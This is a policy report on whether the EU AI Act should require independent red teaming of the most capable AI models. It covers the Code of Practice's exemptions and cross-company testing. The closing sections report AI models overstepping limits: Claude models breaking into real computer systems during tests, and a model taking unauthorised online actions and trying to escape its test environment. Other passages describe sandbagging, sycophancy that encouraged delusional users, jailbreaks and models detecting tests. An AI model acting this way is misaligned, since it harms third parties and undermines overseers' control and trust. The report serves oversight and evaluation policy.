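# Should the EU require independent red teaming of general-purpose AI models?

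## What red teaming is and which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Companies that make the most capable of these models have the heaviest duties, including adversarial testing, or red teaming. Testers try to make a model behave harmfully, or check whether it has harmful abilities, so that the company can deal with problems before someone exploits them. The law allows the company to do this testing itself. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, so whether self-testing is enough is now a practical question.

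### Which models, and whose

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into many different products. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *General-purpose AI models* explains that a model that only spots faulty components on a production line is specialised and falls outside the definition. So does a model that its developer uses only for research or prototyping before any release. A model is also distinct from a product. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use AI through applications built on top of models, while much of the research on testing has concentrated on the models themselves.

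Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses a rule of thumb. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total roughly measures how much computing went into the training. There are exceptions both among models that meet these criteria and among those that don't.

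The stricter duties apply to GPAI models "with systemic risk". Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm that only the most advanced models make possible. The harm can be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread through the many products built on one model. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and has indicated that the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in doing so. A provider may contest the presumption, but its duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold unless the Commission accepts the argument.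 Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

The threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, but it stays at 10^25 while the best models improve every few months, so a model can fall well behind them and still be above it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for providers (the Code), assumed that the duties would reach only 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. By April 2026 tens of models looked set to pass it within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, and the Commission had not committed to updating it. A compulsory testing rule that used the same threshold would also cover a growing number of models.

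A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name, for payment or for free. The provider does not have to be European, and offering a model online counts as placing it on the market, just as offering it for download does. Building a legal-research tool on another company's model does not make a firm that model's provider. A firm that retrains the model becomes a provider only if the retraining takes more than a third of the computing used in the original training.

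The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. The Commission says the Office prefers to begin with technical talks. If talks are not enough, the Office can demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require fixes, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and that they covered independent external evaluation, among other subjects. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

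### The four risks that providers always assess

A provider that signs the Code must search for whatever systemic risks its own model might pose. Four risks it must assess every time:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The worry is that a model makes it much easier for malicious people to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse. Accidents count as well.
- Loss of control. People may become unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it deceives them or resists changes to its goals.
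- Cyber offence. A model might enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure, by automating work that now takes skilled people.
- Harmful manipulation. This is the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe and do, particularly over long conversations in which people do not notice the influence.

Unlike the other risks, loss of control can occur without a malicious user, so it requires a different kind of testing. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also listed threats to fundamental rights among the dangers. These threats are not on the Code's fixed list, but signatories must consider them in their wider search for risks.

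### One exercise from start to finish

Model evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. Red teaming is evaluation in which the testers act as attackers would. The Code lists it as an example method but doesn't define it, and practice varies. An exercise on cyber offence might go roughly like this.

The team first chooses a specific harm, since "cyberattacks" is too vague to test. A usable scenario describes the type of attacker and their skill level, the type of target, and the part of the attack where the attacker would want a model's help.

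Next the team chooses which version of the model to test. The public version refuses many requests, and the provider may also filter its inputs and outputs. Some providers also keep a "helpful-only" version with few or none of these safeguards. Testing the public version shows what an attacker could get today, while testing the helpful-only version shows what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed or if someone stole the model and removed them.

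The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full abilities. A model that fails a task at first may succeed with clearer instructions, more computing time, software tools or some extra training. Testers who give up early will record that the model cannot do a task when they have shown only that it did not do it for them. Signatories must therefore be at least as skilled at elicitation as the attackers in their scenario, and must give the model the tools it would have in ordinary use. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test.

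The team records its prompts, settings, tools and outputs throughout the test, including failed attempts. Failures matter because one success in three tries is a very different finding from one in three thousand, and nobody can repeat the test without a full record. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories' reports to the AI Office must contain five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves.

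Judging the results takes people who know the field, because an output that looks dull can supply the one step an attacker lacked, while an alarming one can be useless. The natural comparison is between what an attacker could do with the model and what the same attacker could do without it. The provider then compares the findings with risk levels it defined beforehand, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is too high, a signatory must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. A good retest includes close variants of the original prompts, because a fix may block only the exact wording.

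### Abilities, tendencies and safeguards

A red team may test any of three things, and a method that works well for one can work poorly for another.

To test for dangerous abilities, the team removes as many safeguards as possible and tries hard to draw out the most the model can do. To test the model's own tendencies ("propensities" in the Code), the team checks whether it lies, exceeds its instructions or resists correction when nobody is steering it towards harm. Heavy prompting or an obviously artificial setting would spoil that result. To test the strength of safeguards, the team attacks the version that customers will use, filters included, and looks at how much effort it takes to get through.

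A model can be highly capable and have strong safeguards, or behave well and have weak ones, so saying that it "passed red teaming" means little unless we know what the team tested. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack proves only that this team did not find one with the skills, access and time it had.

Tendencies are also harder to test because models increasingly detect that they are being tested. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a warning from OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam that people are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some distant goal.

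### How red teaming differs from benchmarks and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Grading is usually automatic. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* describes software that compares the model's replies with an answer key, runs the code the model wrote, or has a second AI score the response. This makes benchmarks cheap to run and good for comparing models. But the questions stay the same, so if they leak into the training data, a model can recall answers it could not have worked out. A red team changes its approach in response to what the model does, as an attacker would, so two red teams may reach different results on the same model.

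In an audit, as this report uses the term, an auditor checks whether a company has adequate safety procedures and whether its staff followed them, mostly by reading documents and interviewing people. A company could follow all its procedures and still release a model that a competent attacker could turn to harmful use within an afternoon.

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document in Washington promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, NPR reported. Under that wording, a company could keep its promise by having an outsider review its practices, without any outsider testing its models.

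"Red teaming" also has an older meaning in computer security, where it means trying to break into an organisation's networks or buildings. The Code also includes this kind of red teaming, to check whether someone could steal a model, but it is separate from testing how the model behaves.

### Who does the testing

A provider's own staff can do the red teaming. They know the model, can test it while it is still in training, and don't have to share confidential information with another organisation. But they have a conflict of interest, because their employer wants to release the model.

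The provider can bring in outsiders, such as a specialist nonprofit, a firm or a university group, for a different perspective and for knowledge of particular fields that the company may lack. To count as an independent external evaluator under the Code, an outsider must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in its management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide, which is few compared with the number of models now approaching the EU threshold.

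Public bodies can also test models, and several governments have set up scientific institutes to do so. A speaker in a discussion on Lawfare counted ten such institutes or similar offices worldwide, and the EU AI Office was the only regulator among them.

Outside testing can add to the provider's own testing or replace it, and people often use evidence about one arrangement to argue about the other. The Code calls for outside evaluation in addition to internal evaluation, with exceptions. When outside testing is added in this way, the argument for it is that outsiders may find important problems the staff missed, even with little time and limited access. The main objections are that it causes delay, gives more people access to secrets, and has scarce specialists repeat work that others have done. A provider might also test less thoroughly itself once it can point to someone else's report.

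If outsiders replaced the provider's staff, the company would no longer test its own models, though it might still choose and pay the testers. The quality of the testing would then depend entirely on the outsiders' skill, access and time. The company's engineers would also stop running the tests that catch flaws during development, when they are easiest to fix. Evidence that outsiders work under poor conditions is therefore a serious objection to replacing staff with them. It is a much weaker objection to adding outsiders alongside staff, and may just be a reason to demand better conditions.

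Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies hold all the bargaining power and that only a legal mandate that also covers how extensive the tests must be would change that. One reason for hesitation is the state of the science. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that accuracy falls as systems become more complex. A legal duty could make weak tests seem more reliable than they are. But this objection applies just as much to the tests that providers must already run on their own models, so it cannot settle who should run them. Should the EU require testing by outsiders engaged for the purpose or by a public body, and if so, for which models and on what terms?

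## What EU law and the Code now ask of providers

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. As part of this evaluation, providers must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists three further duties: assessing and mitigating risks, monitoring and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against cyberattack. Article 55 does not mention outside testers.

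Recital 114 mentions independent external testing. Recitals are the numbered explanations that open an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers should evaluate their models, particularly before first placing them on the market, and should test them adversarially "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The word "or" means that a provider whose own staff do all the testing has used one of the recital's two options. "As appropriate" is vaguer, and a regulator might argue that internal testing alone is not appropriate for an especially dangerous model, but it would still have to base that argument on Article 55.

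Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers must keep up to date and give to the AI Office on request. Its second section applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must describe how they evaluated the model, the results, and the criteria and metrics they used. "Where applicable", they must also describe their measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". The section therefore requires providers to document any external testing they did, but doesn't require them to do any.

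A provider could therefore comply with the Act without any outsider ever testing its model, as long as its own tests were good enough.

### What the Code adds

Companies that sign the Code accept a stricter rule. Appendix 3.5 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, final text, July 2025) requires both the signatory's own teams and independent external evaluators to test the model. They must do so for each systemic risk the signatory has identified, including at least the four that every signatory must assess.

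The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, and technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must have proper information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets their work requires them to access. The signatory must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources, by the same standards that the Code sets for internal teams. It may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission.

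All this is part of what the Code calls the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before placing the model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reason to think its original case for the model's safety no longer holds, and normally every six months for its most capable models. But it need not redo parts that are still appropriate, so later assessments will not always involve outsiders. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter, often automated checks, which do not involve outsiders.

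The Code does not specify how much of the testing external evaluators should do. Their evaluations must meet the same scientific standards as internal ones, but a signatory could ask them to investigate a risk broadly or only a fairly narrow part of it. In its Model Report to the AI Office, the signatory must explain why it chose these evaluators, describe the access they had, and state whether and how their input affected the decision to release the model.

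There are two exceptions. A signatory may do without outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if the signatory looked for qualified evaluators early enough and could not find any.

### How a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer

To use the "similarly safe or safer" exception in Appendix 2 of the Code, a signatory must compare its new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been through the full risk assessment, with the signatory finding its risks acceptable and the AI Office receiving its Model Report, or have already been on the market when the Code came out in July 2025. The signatory must also know the reference model well enough to judge it. A signatory is presumed to know its own models this well, but for another company's model it needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the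 model's parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights). There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to pass three tests against the reference model:

1. The signatory, having gone through the process of identifying risks, does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
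2. The new model scores no higher on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor increases in capability if they do not materially increase the risk.
3. There are no known differences between the models, for instance in their design, tendencies, tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and no other reasonable grounds to think that it is greater.

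If the signatory is unsure because its measurements contain errors or it lacks information about the reference model, it must leave a safety margin wide enough to account for that uncertainty.

The exemption makes sense in principle. A company may release several versions of one model in a year, most of them weaker than the main one, and evaluators who spend a month on each weak version have less time for the strong ones. But the option of using an older model as the reference is generous. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment or any outside testing. In a statement published with the European Commission's text of the Code, the chairs who drafted it named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. A new model could in principle avoid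 outside testing because it matches one of these, even though no outsider had to test that model either. New flagship models are well past that level, so this gap in the rules matters mainly for smaller and cheaper models.

### Three invented models

Suppose a signatory called Northlight has a new flagship model, Heron, which is better than any of its earlier models at hacking and biology and can work for longer without supervision. Heron fails the benchmark test for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, so Northlight must have outsiders test it for all three before release. But the exemption applies to each risk separately, so if Heron is no more persuasive than its predecessor, Northlight could claim the exemption for harmful manipulation alone.

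Northlight probably could not avoid outside testing by releasing Heron in small steps. Suppose Heron's predecessor scored 60 on a hacking benchmark and Heron scores 75. Northlight might release five updates, each three points better than the last, and describe each as a minor increase. If it has to compare every update with the original model, this soon fails, because the last three updates are 9, 12 and 15 points ahead. The strategy works only if each update can serve as the reference for the next. The Code does not expressly rule this out. However, a reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes an exempted model as one that has skipped parts of it. The better reading is that an exempted update cannot become the next reference.

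Now Northlight trains Heron Lite, a smaller model in the Heron family that is cheap to run and which we assume is still above the EU threshold. Heron has completed its full assessment, so it can be the reference, and Heron Lite scores no higher than Heron on any relevant benchmark. If the other two tests are also met, Northlight can release Heron Lite without outside evaluators. It also doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it.

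The obvious way to abuse this exemption is to get low scores on purpose, or at least not to mind getting them. Northlight runs the benchmarks itself, so it could choose ones on which small models do badly, or give Heron Lite fewer tools and less time than a real attacker would. The Code limits this by requiring benchmarks that are at least state of the art. Northlight must run them under the same rules as its other evaluations, which require it to try as hard as the relevant attackers would. It must also justify the exemption in writing to the AI Office. However, no outsider checks the scores before release, and words like "negligible" and "minor" leave the company considerable discretion.

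Low scores do not qualify a model for the exemption if its safeguards or manner of release differ from those of the stronger model. Suppose Heron is available only through Northlight's own servers, while anyone can download Heron Lite. People who download Heron Lite can strip out its safeguards, and Northlight cannot take the copies back. An attacker might then do more with the weaker model than with the stronger one. That is a materially different route to harm, so Heron Lite should lose the exemption even though it scores lower on every benchmark.

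The exemption can also lapse. If Northlight later finds Heron's risks unacceptable, Heron stops being a safe reference model. Northlight then has six months to find another reference model for Heron Lite or to do everything it skipped, including the outside evaluation. Heron Lite can stay on the market in the meantime, unless the new information shows that its own risks are unacceptable too.

The third model is Kestrel, a flagship from another signatory. The company publishes a call for evaluators, keeps it open for 20 business days, and gets no suitable answer. It may then go ahead with internal testing only. The 20-day call is an example in the Code, not a fixed minimum, but the company must search early and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty of having no external evaluation when it decides whether Kestrel's risks are acceptable. That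 uncertainty might change the decision if internal tests put Kestrel just below the level of hacking ability at which the company would hold back a model, but it probably won't if Kestrel is well below that level.

This exception is easier to abuse than the one for similar models, because the company writes the call. It could offer a low fee, demand sweeping secrecy, or set a start date that no busy laboratory can meet. The Code does not set a fee, but it requires adequate access, time and resources, so a call that offered too little of these would not be a serious search. The Code also lists what makes an evaluator qualified, so it is harder to reject applicants on invented grounds. The company must also show in its Model Report that it met the conditions for the exception.

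Two things weaken these limits. First, the AI Office does not approve the exception in advance. Second, although the Model Report is due by the day of release, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. An interim report then covers the company's reasons for releasing the model, including the role of outside evaluators, but the detailed justification for having none can wait for the full report. Officials may therefore not learn whether the search was serious until customers have been using Kestrel for three weeks.

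The other weakness is that the market for external evaluators is still developing. The European Commission accepts this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), along with the possibility that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent, and it plans to take both into account in enforcement. This is fair to a company that made an honest search and found nobody, but it also makes it harder to catch one that did not look very hard.

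The exceptions can also be combined. Kestrel went through the full assessment, and the company had a valid reason for not using outside evaluators, so Kestrel can serve as a safe reference model. The company could then release Kestrel Lite as similarly safe, and no outsider would have tested either model before release. The Code does not require a reference model to have had an outside evaluation. This seems the easiest gap in the exceptions to close, because the Code could require an outside evaluation of at least one model in the family.

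### Outside testing after release

External evaluators still have a role in Kestrel's case once the model is on the market. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators adequate free access to the model, to help the signatories monitor it. The only exemption here is for similarly safe or safer models, so a failed search for evaluators before release does not exempt a signatory.

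The evaluators get the most capable version on the market for the risk in question, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if there is one. Where available, they can also see both versions' chain of thought, the working text that many models produce before they answer. The company can provide access over the internet, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by letting people download the model.

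Under Appendix 3.5, the company appoints evaluators for its own assessment. For testing after release, it publishes criteria and evaluators apply. The company still selects them, but a university group it would not have thought of hiring can put itself forward. Samwald and colleagues added some protection for those who are accepted. The company may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train its models on their test runs without express permission. It also may not retaliate, by legal or technical means, for their testing or for what they publish.

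The protection covers only evaluators who do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety, or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's public procedure for disclosing weaknesses. Under that procedure, the company cannot delay publication beyond 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

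Testing after release is better for some purposes than testing before it, because there is no launch date to meet and evaluators can study the model as people really use it. But by then the model is out, and if it can be downloaded, a finding may come too late to change much. The Code also leaves the company to decide how many evaluators and how much access are "adequate", since it defines neither. Small and medium-sized signatories can ask the AI Office for help with both forms of outside testing.

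### How the rule came about

The idea of involving outside experts goes back at least to June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act. Parliament proposed a new Article 28b for "foundation models", roughly what the final law calls GPAI models. Law firms disagreed about how strict this article was. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* lists comprehensive testing "with the involvement of independent experts" among the things developers would need to do. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) says providers "may seek to rely on independent experts". Sidley is closer to the wording, which gave evaluation with independent experts as an example of a suitable method. Even so, the article included outside experts in its operative text and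 applied to foundation models in general.

The final Act of 2024 kept the duty of adversarial testing only for models with systemic risk, and it moved outside testing to a recital, as an alternative to testing by the company.

The question of external testing arose again in the first draft of the Code, in November 2024. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes sub-measure 17.1, under which signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The AI Office or suitable third parties could do the testing. The drafters said outside testers would make risk assessments more accurate and allow people outside the company to have more confidence in the results.

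The Decoder pointed out that the Act itself contained no such requirement. It also said it was unclear who could test the most complex models, or whether the AI Office had the expertise. Testers would need to understand the most advanced technology in depth and keep what they learned confidential. The draft then went to about 1,000 stakeholders in four working groups.

By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters were focusing on making the Code shorter and clearer. In their introduction, on Digital Watch's page *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they describe a simpler structure with clarifications and essential details, and promise one more round of changes in response to feedback. The chairs later wrote, in their statement accompanying the European Commission's final text, that providers, civil society and independent experts had given feedback, and that the work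 had involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

The final Code's rule on outside testing, Appendix 3.5, has two exceptions that were not in the first draft's Sub-measure 17.1, and the AI Office is no longer among the suggested testers. In other ways the rule became stricter. The first draft called for "sufficient" testing without defining it, while the final text lists the qualifications evaluators need and the resources they must get. The final text also requires outsiders to evaluate the model itself, whereas the first draft allowed outside work to include a review of the company's own evidence.

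The chairs were writing for a small group of companies that should rarely fail to find an evaluator, which helps explain the exceptions. If many more models cross the threshold and their providers all draw on the same small pool of evaluators, failed searches could become common even when everyone acts in good faith.

### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier version of the list had 28 names. Eight of those, none of them a major developer, no longer appear, and one new name has been added. The total is a poor guide to how many advanced models the Code covers, because providers can sign even if they have no model with systemic risk, and many signatories are small or specialised firms.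 The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. For outside testing this makes no difference, since Appendix 3.5 is in that chapter and applies to xAI as it does to OpenAI. The company just has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

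Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign any part of it, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta argued signing would hold back new development and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to the technology. Meta was objecting to the Code as a whole, of which outside testing is only one part. UGGC Avocats, by contrast, called the Code's voluntary status regrettable in a way.

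A company that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act, including Article 55. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it has to show by "other adequate means" that it complies, and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission also expects it to explain why those measures are enough, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. A non-signatory would not be in breach merely because it had no outside evaluators, but it would have to explain this departure from Appendix 3.5. It might argue that its internal teams are strong enough, or that some other check serves the same purpose.

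The guidelines say that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access so that officials can evaluate their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, a company that signs only some chapters loses these advantages for the rest.

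Under the guidelines, only harmonised standards, the official EU technical standards that have yet to replace the Code, can create a presumption of compliance. UGGC Avocats therefore goes too far in describing the main benefit of signing as a "presumption of compliance". According to the Code's opening pages, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Nor does a signatory automatically break the law by neglecting Appendix 3.5, since it may be able to show that it met Article 55 in another way. That would be hard to argue after promising to use outsiders, particularly now that the Commission is checking. By 1 September 2026, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

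Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. The Code may have changed by then, because the European Commission has undertaken to review it at least every two years, which puts the first review no later than the summer of 2027. Until then, much depends on how signatories and officials interpret the Code's vaguer terms. They can settle this in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which exists to make companies apply the Code consistently.

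## What outside testers find that company testers miss

The case for compulsory outside testing depends largely on whether outsiders find dangerous flaws that a provider's own staff miss, and there are good reasons to expect that they do. People who work on a model together tend to share ideas about how it will fail, and they build their tests around failures they have seen before. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, point out that companies do much of this work internally and publish it late or never, which lets blind spots develop. Designing a test scenario also involves so many choices that no single team can try them all. State evaluators can also draw on national security information, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from the UK AI Security Institute's first year.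 Finally, even an honest employee who gets an ambiguous result two days before a release has some reason to read it as harmless.

Company staff know the model better than outside testers do and usually have more computing power for tests. When they find a flaw, an engineer may be able to fix it the next day, while an outside tester first has to write it up and convince someone at the company.

So outside testers could be worse than the company's own at finding problems in a given model and still be worth having, provided they miss different ones.

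### What two teams would miss

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model has 100 serious flaws. The in-house team has a 0.6 chance of catching each one, and the outside team has a 0.5 chance. The share of flaws that both teams miss is:

*m*₁ × *m*₂ + ρ × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares of flaws that each team misses when working alone (0.4 and 0.5), and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is zero if the second team is just as likely to miss a flaw that the first team missed as any other flaw, and higher if the teams tend to overlook the same flaws. If ρ is zero, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If ρ is 0.5, it gives 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.245, or about 0.32.

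| Who tests | Flaws missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| In-house team only | 40 |
| Outside team only | 50 |
| Both teams, misses unrelated | 20 |
| Both teams, correlation of 0.5 | 32 |

If the two groups' misses are uncorrelated, the outsiders catch 20 of the 40 flaws that the staff missed. With a correlation of 0.5, they catch only 8. At about 0.8, the highest correlation possible with these numbers, they catch none. Replacing the staff with outsiders raises the number of missed flaws from 40 to 50.

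An outside team can make up for having less skill if it tends to miss different flaws than the staff do. A team that caught only 20 flaws in 100, but whose misses were uncorrelated with the staff's, would also bring the total missed down to 32. If the company instead spent the money on a second in-house team that was as good as the first, but whose misses had a correlation of 0.8 with the first team's, the two in-house teams together would miss 35.

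The correlation is unlikely to be zero in practice, even if the teams never speak, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half of 100 flaws are easy, and the staff catch 90% of them and the outsiders 80%. The other half are hard, and the staff catch 30% and the outsiders 20%. Each team's average catch rate is the same as before. But together they now miss 29 flaws, 28 of them hard, even if their misses are unrelated within each half.

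The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally serious, that someone fixes every flaw a team catches, and that the staff work equally hard whether or not they expect outside testers. At least one of the cases below contradicts the last assumption.

### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its filters so the other could test properly. Bowman and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's half, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They found no severe misalignment, meaning none of the models seemed to be pursuing seriously harmful aims of its own. They judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved overall as Anthropic's models. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the testers expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests,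 including some about terrorism and illegal drugs. Every model except o3 was also sometimes sycophantic, agreeing too much with the user. In the worst cases, models from both companies ended up encouraging users who appeared to be delusional.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's trained safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which kept them from making false statements but also made them less useful.

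By its own account, OpenAI learned little about its models' main weaknesses from Anthropic's tests. It wrote that the problems Anthropic identified generally matched its existing priorities, and that its internal tests had already shown similar strengths in its reasoning models. But some of Anthropic's tests examined less common behaviour, such as whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing to the press, and OpenAI welcomed them as a check on behaviour that its own benchmarks didn't cover.

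Outside testing can inform the public even when the company learns nothing from it. A company has a reason to say it already knew what an outsider found. But even if OpenAI did know about the weaknesses in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both models were on the market with them, and customers could now read a rival's account of them.

It is hard to tell what either company changed because of the testing, since both might well have made the same changes anyway. OpenAI pointed to large improvements on misuse and sycophancy in GPT-5, but it launched that model in early August, only weeks after the testing ended. Bowman and colleagues reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1, and Anthropic changed the standing instructions it gives its models.

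The exercise also shows how much unfamiliarity can hinder outside testers. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts, almost certainly because the software presented the tools in an unfamiliar way. Anthropic could not test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the model did not work with its software, and it had no access to the models' private reasoning. Outside testers also lose much of their advantage when they rely on a fixed set of old attacks. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations in which human red-teamers had earlier defeated OpenAI's own models, and Claude resisted most of them. OpenAI said this was to be expected, since the attackers had been working against other models.

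Some evidence suggests that different methods find different flaws. In most of Anthropic's tests, o3 did better than the Claude models on misuse. That advantage disappeared when Bowman and colleagues used a second automated tester, which chose its own lines of attack and favoured many short conversations over a few long ones. However, both testers and the judge that scored the results were versions of Claude. An evaluator who uses a provider's own model to test and grade that provider's products may inherit the model's blind spots, which would raise the correlation.

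### Incidents on the live internet

More serious cases emerged in the summer of 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing. The models in all these tests were running without their usual safeguards against hacking.

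Anthropic had seen the problem before the institute did. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the incidents partly to two tendencies the company had described when releasing earlier models. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence against its original assumption. The other is a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task.

But the institute did add something by testing under different conditions. In Anthropic's three incidents, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The confusing set-up could therefore be to blame. The institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so a mistaken connection cannot explain what the model did in that test.

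Anthropic then changed its testing considerably. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) describes a system that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or reach the internet unexpectedly, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company moved its riskiest cyber tests into stronger isolation and told outside evaluators to check their environments before starting, state clearly which targets a model may attack, and monitor the model in real time. Anthropic was responding to its own discoveries as well as the institute's. An outside evaluation partner had also caused part of the problem by building the misconfigured environment.

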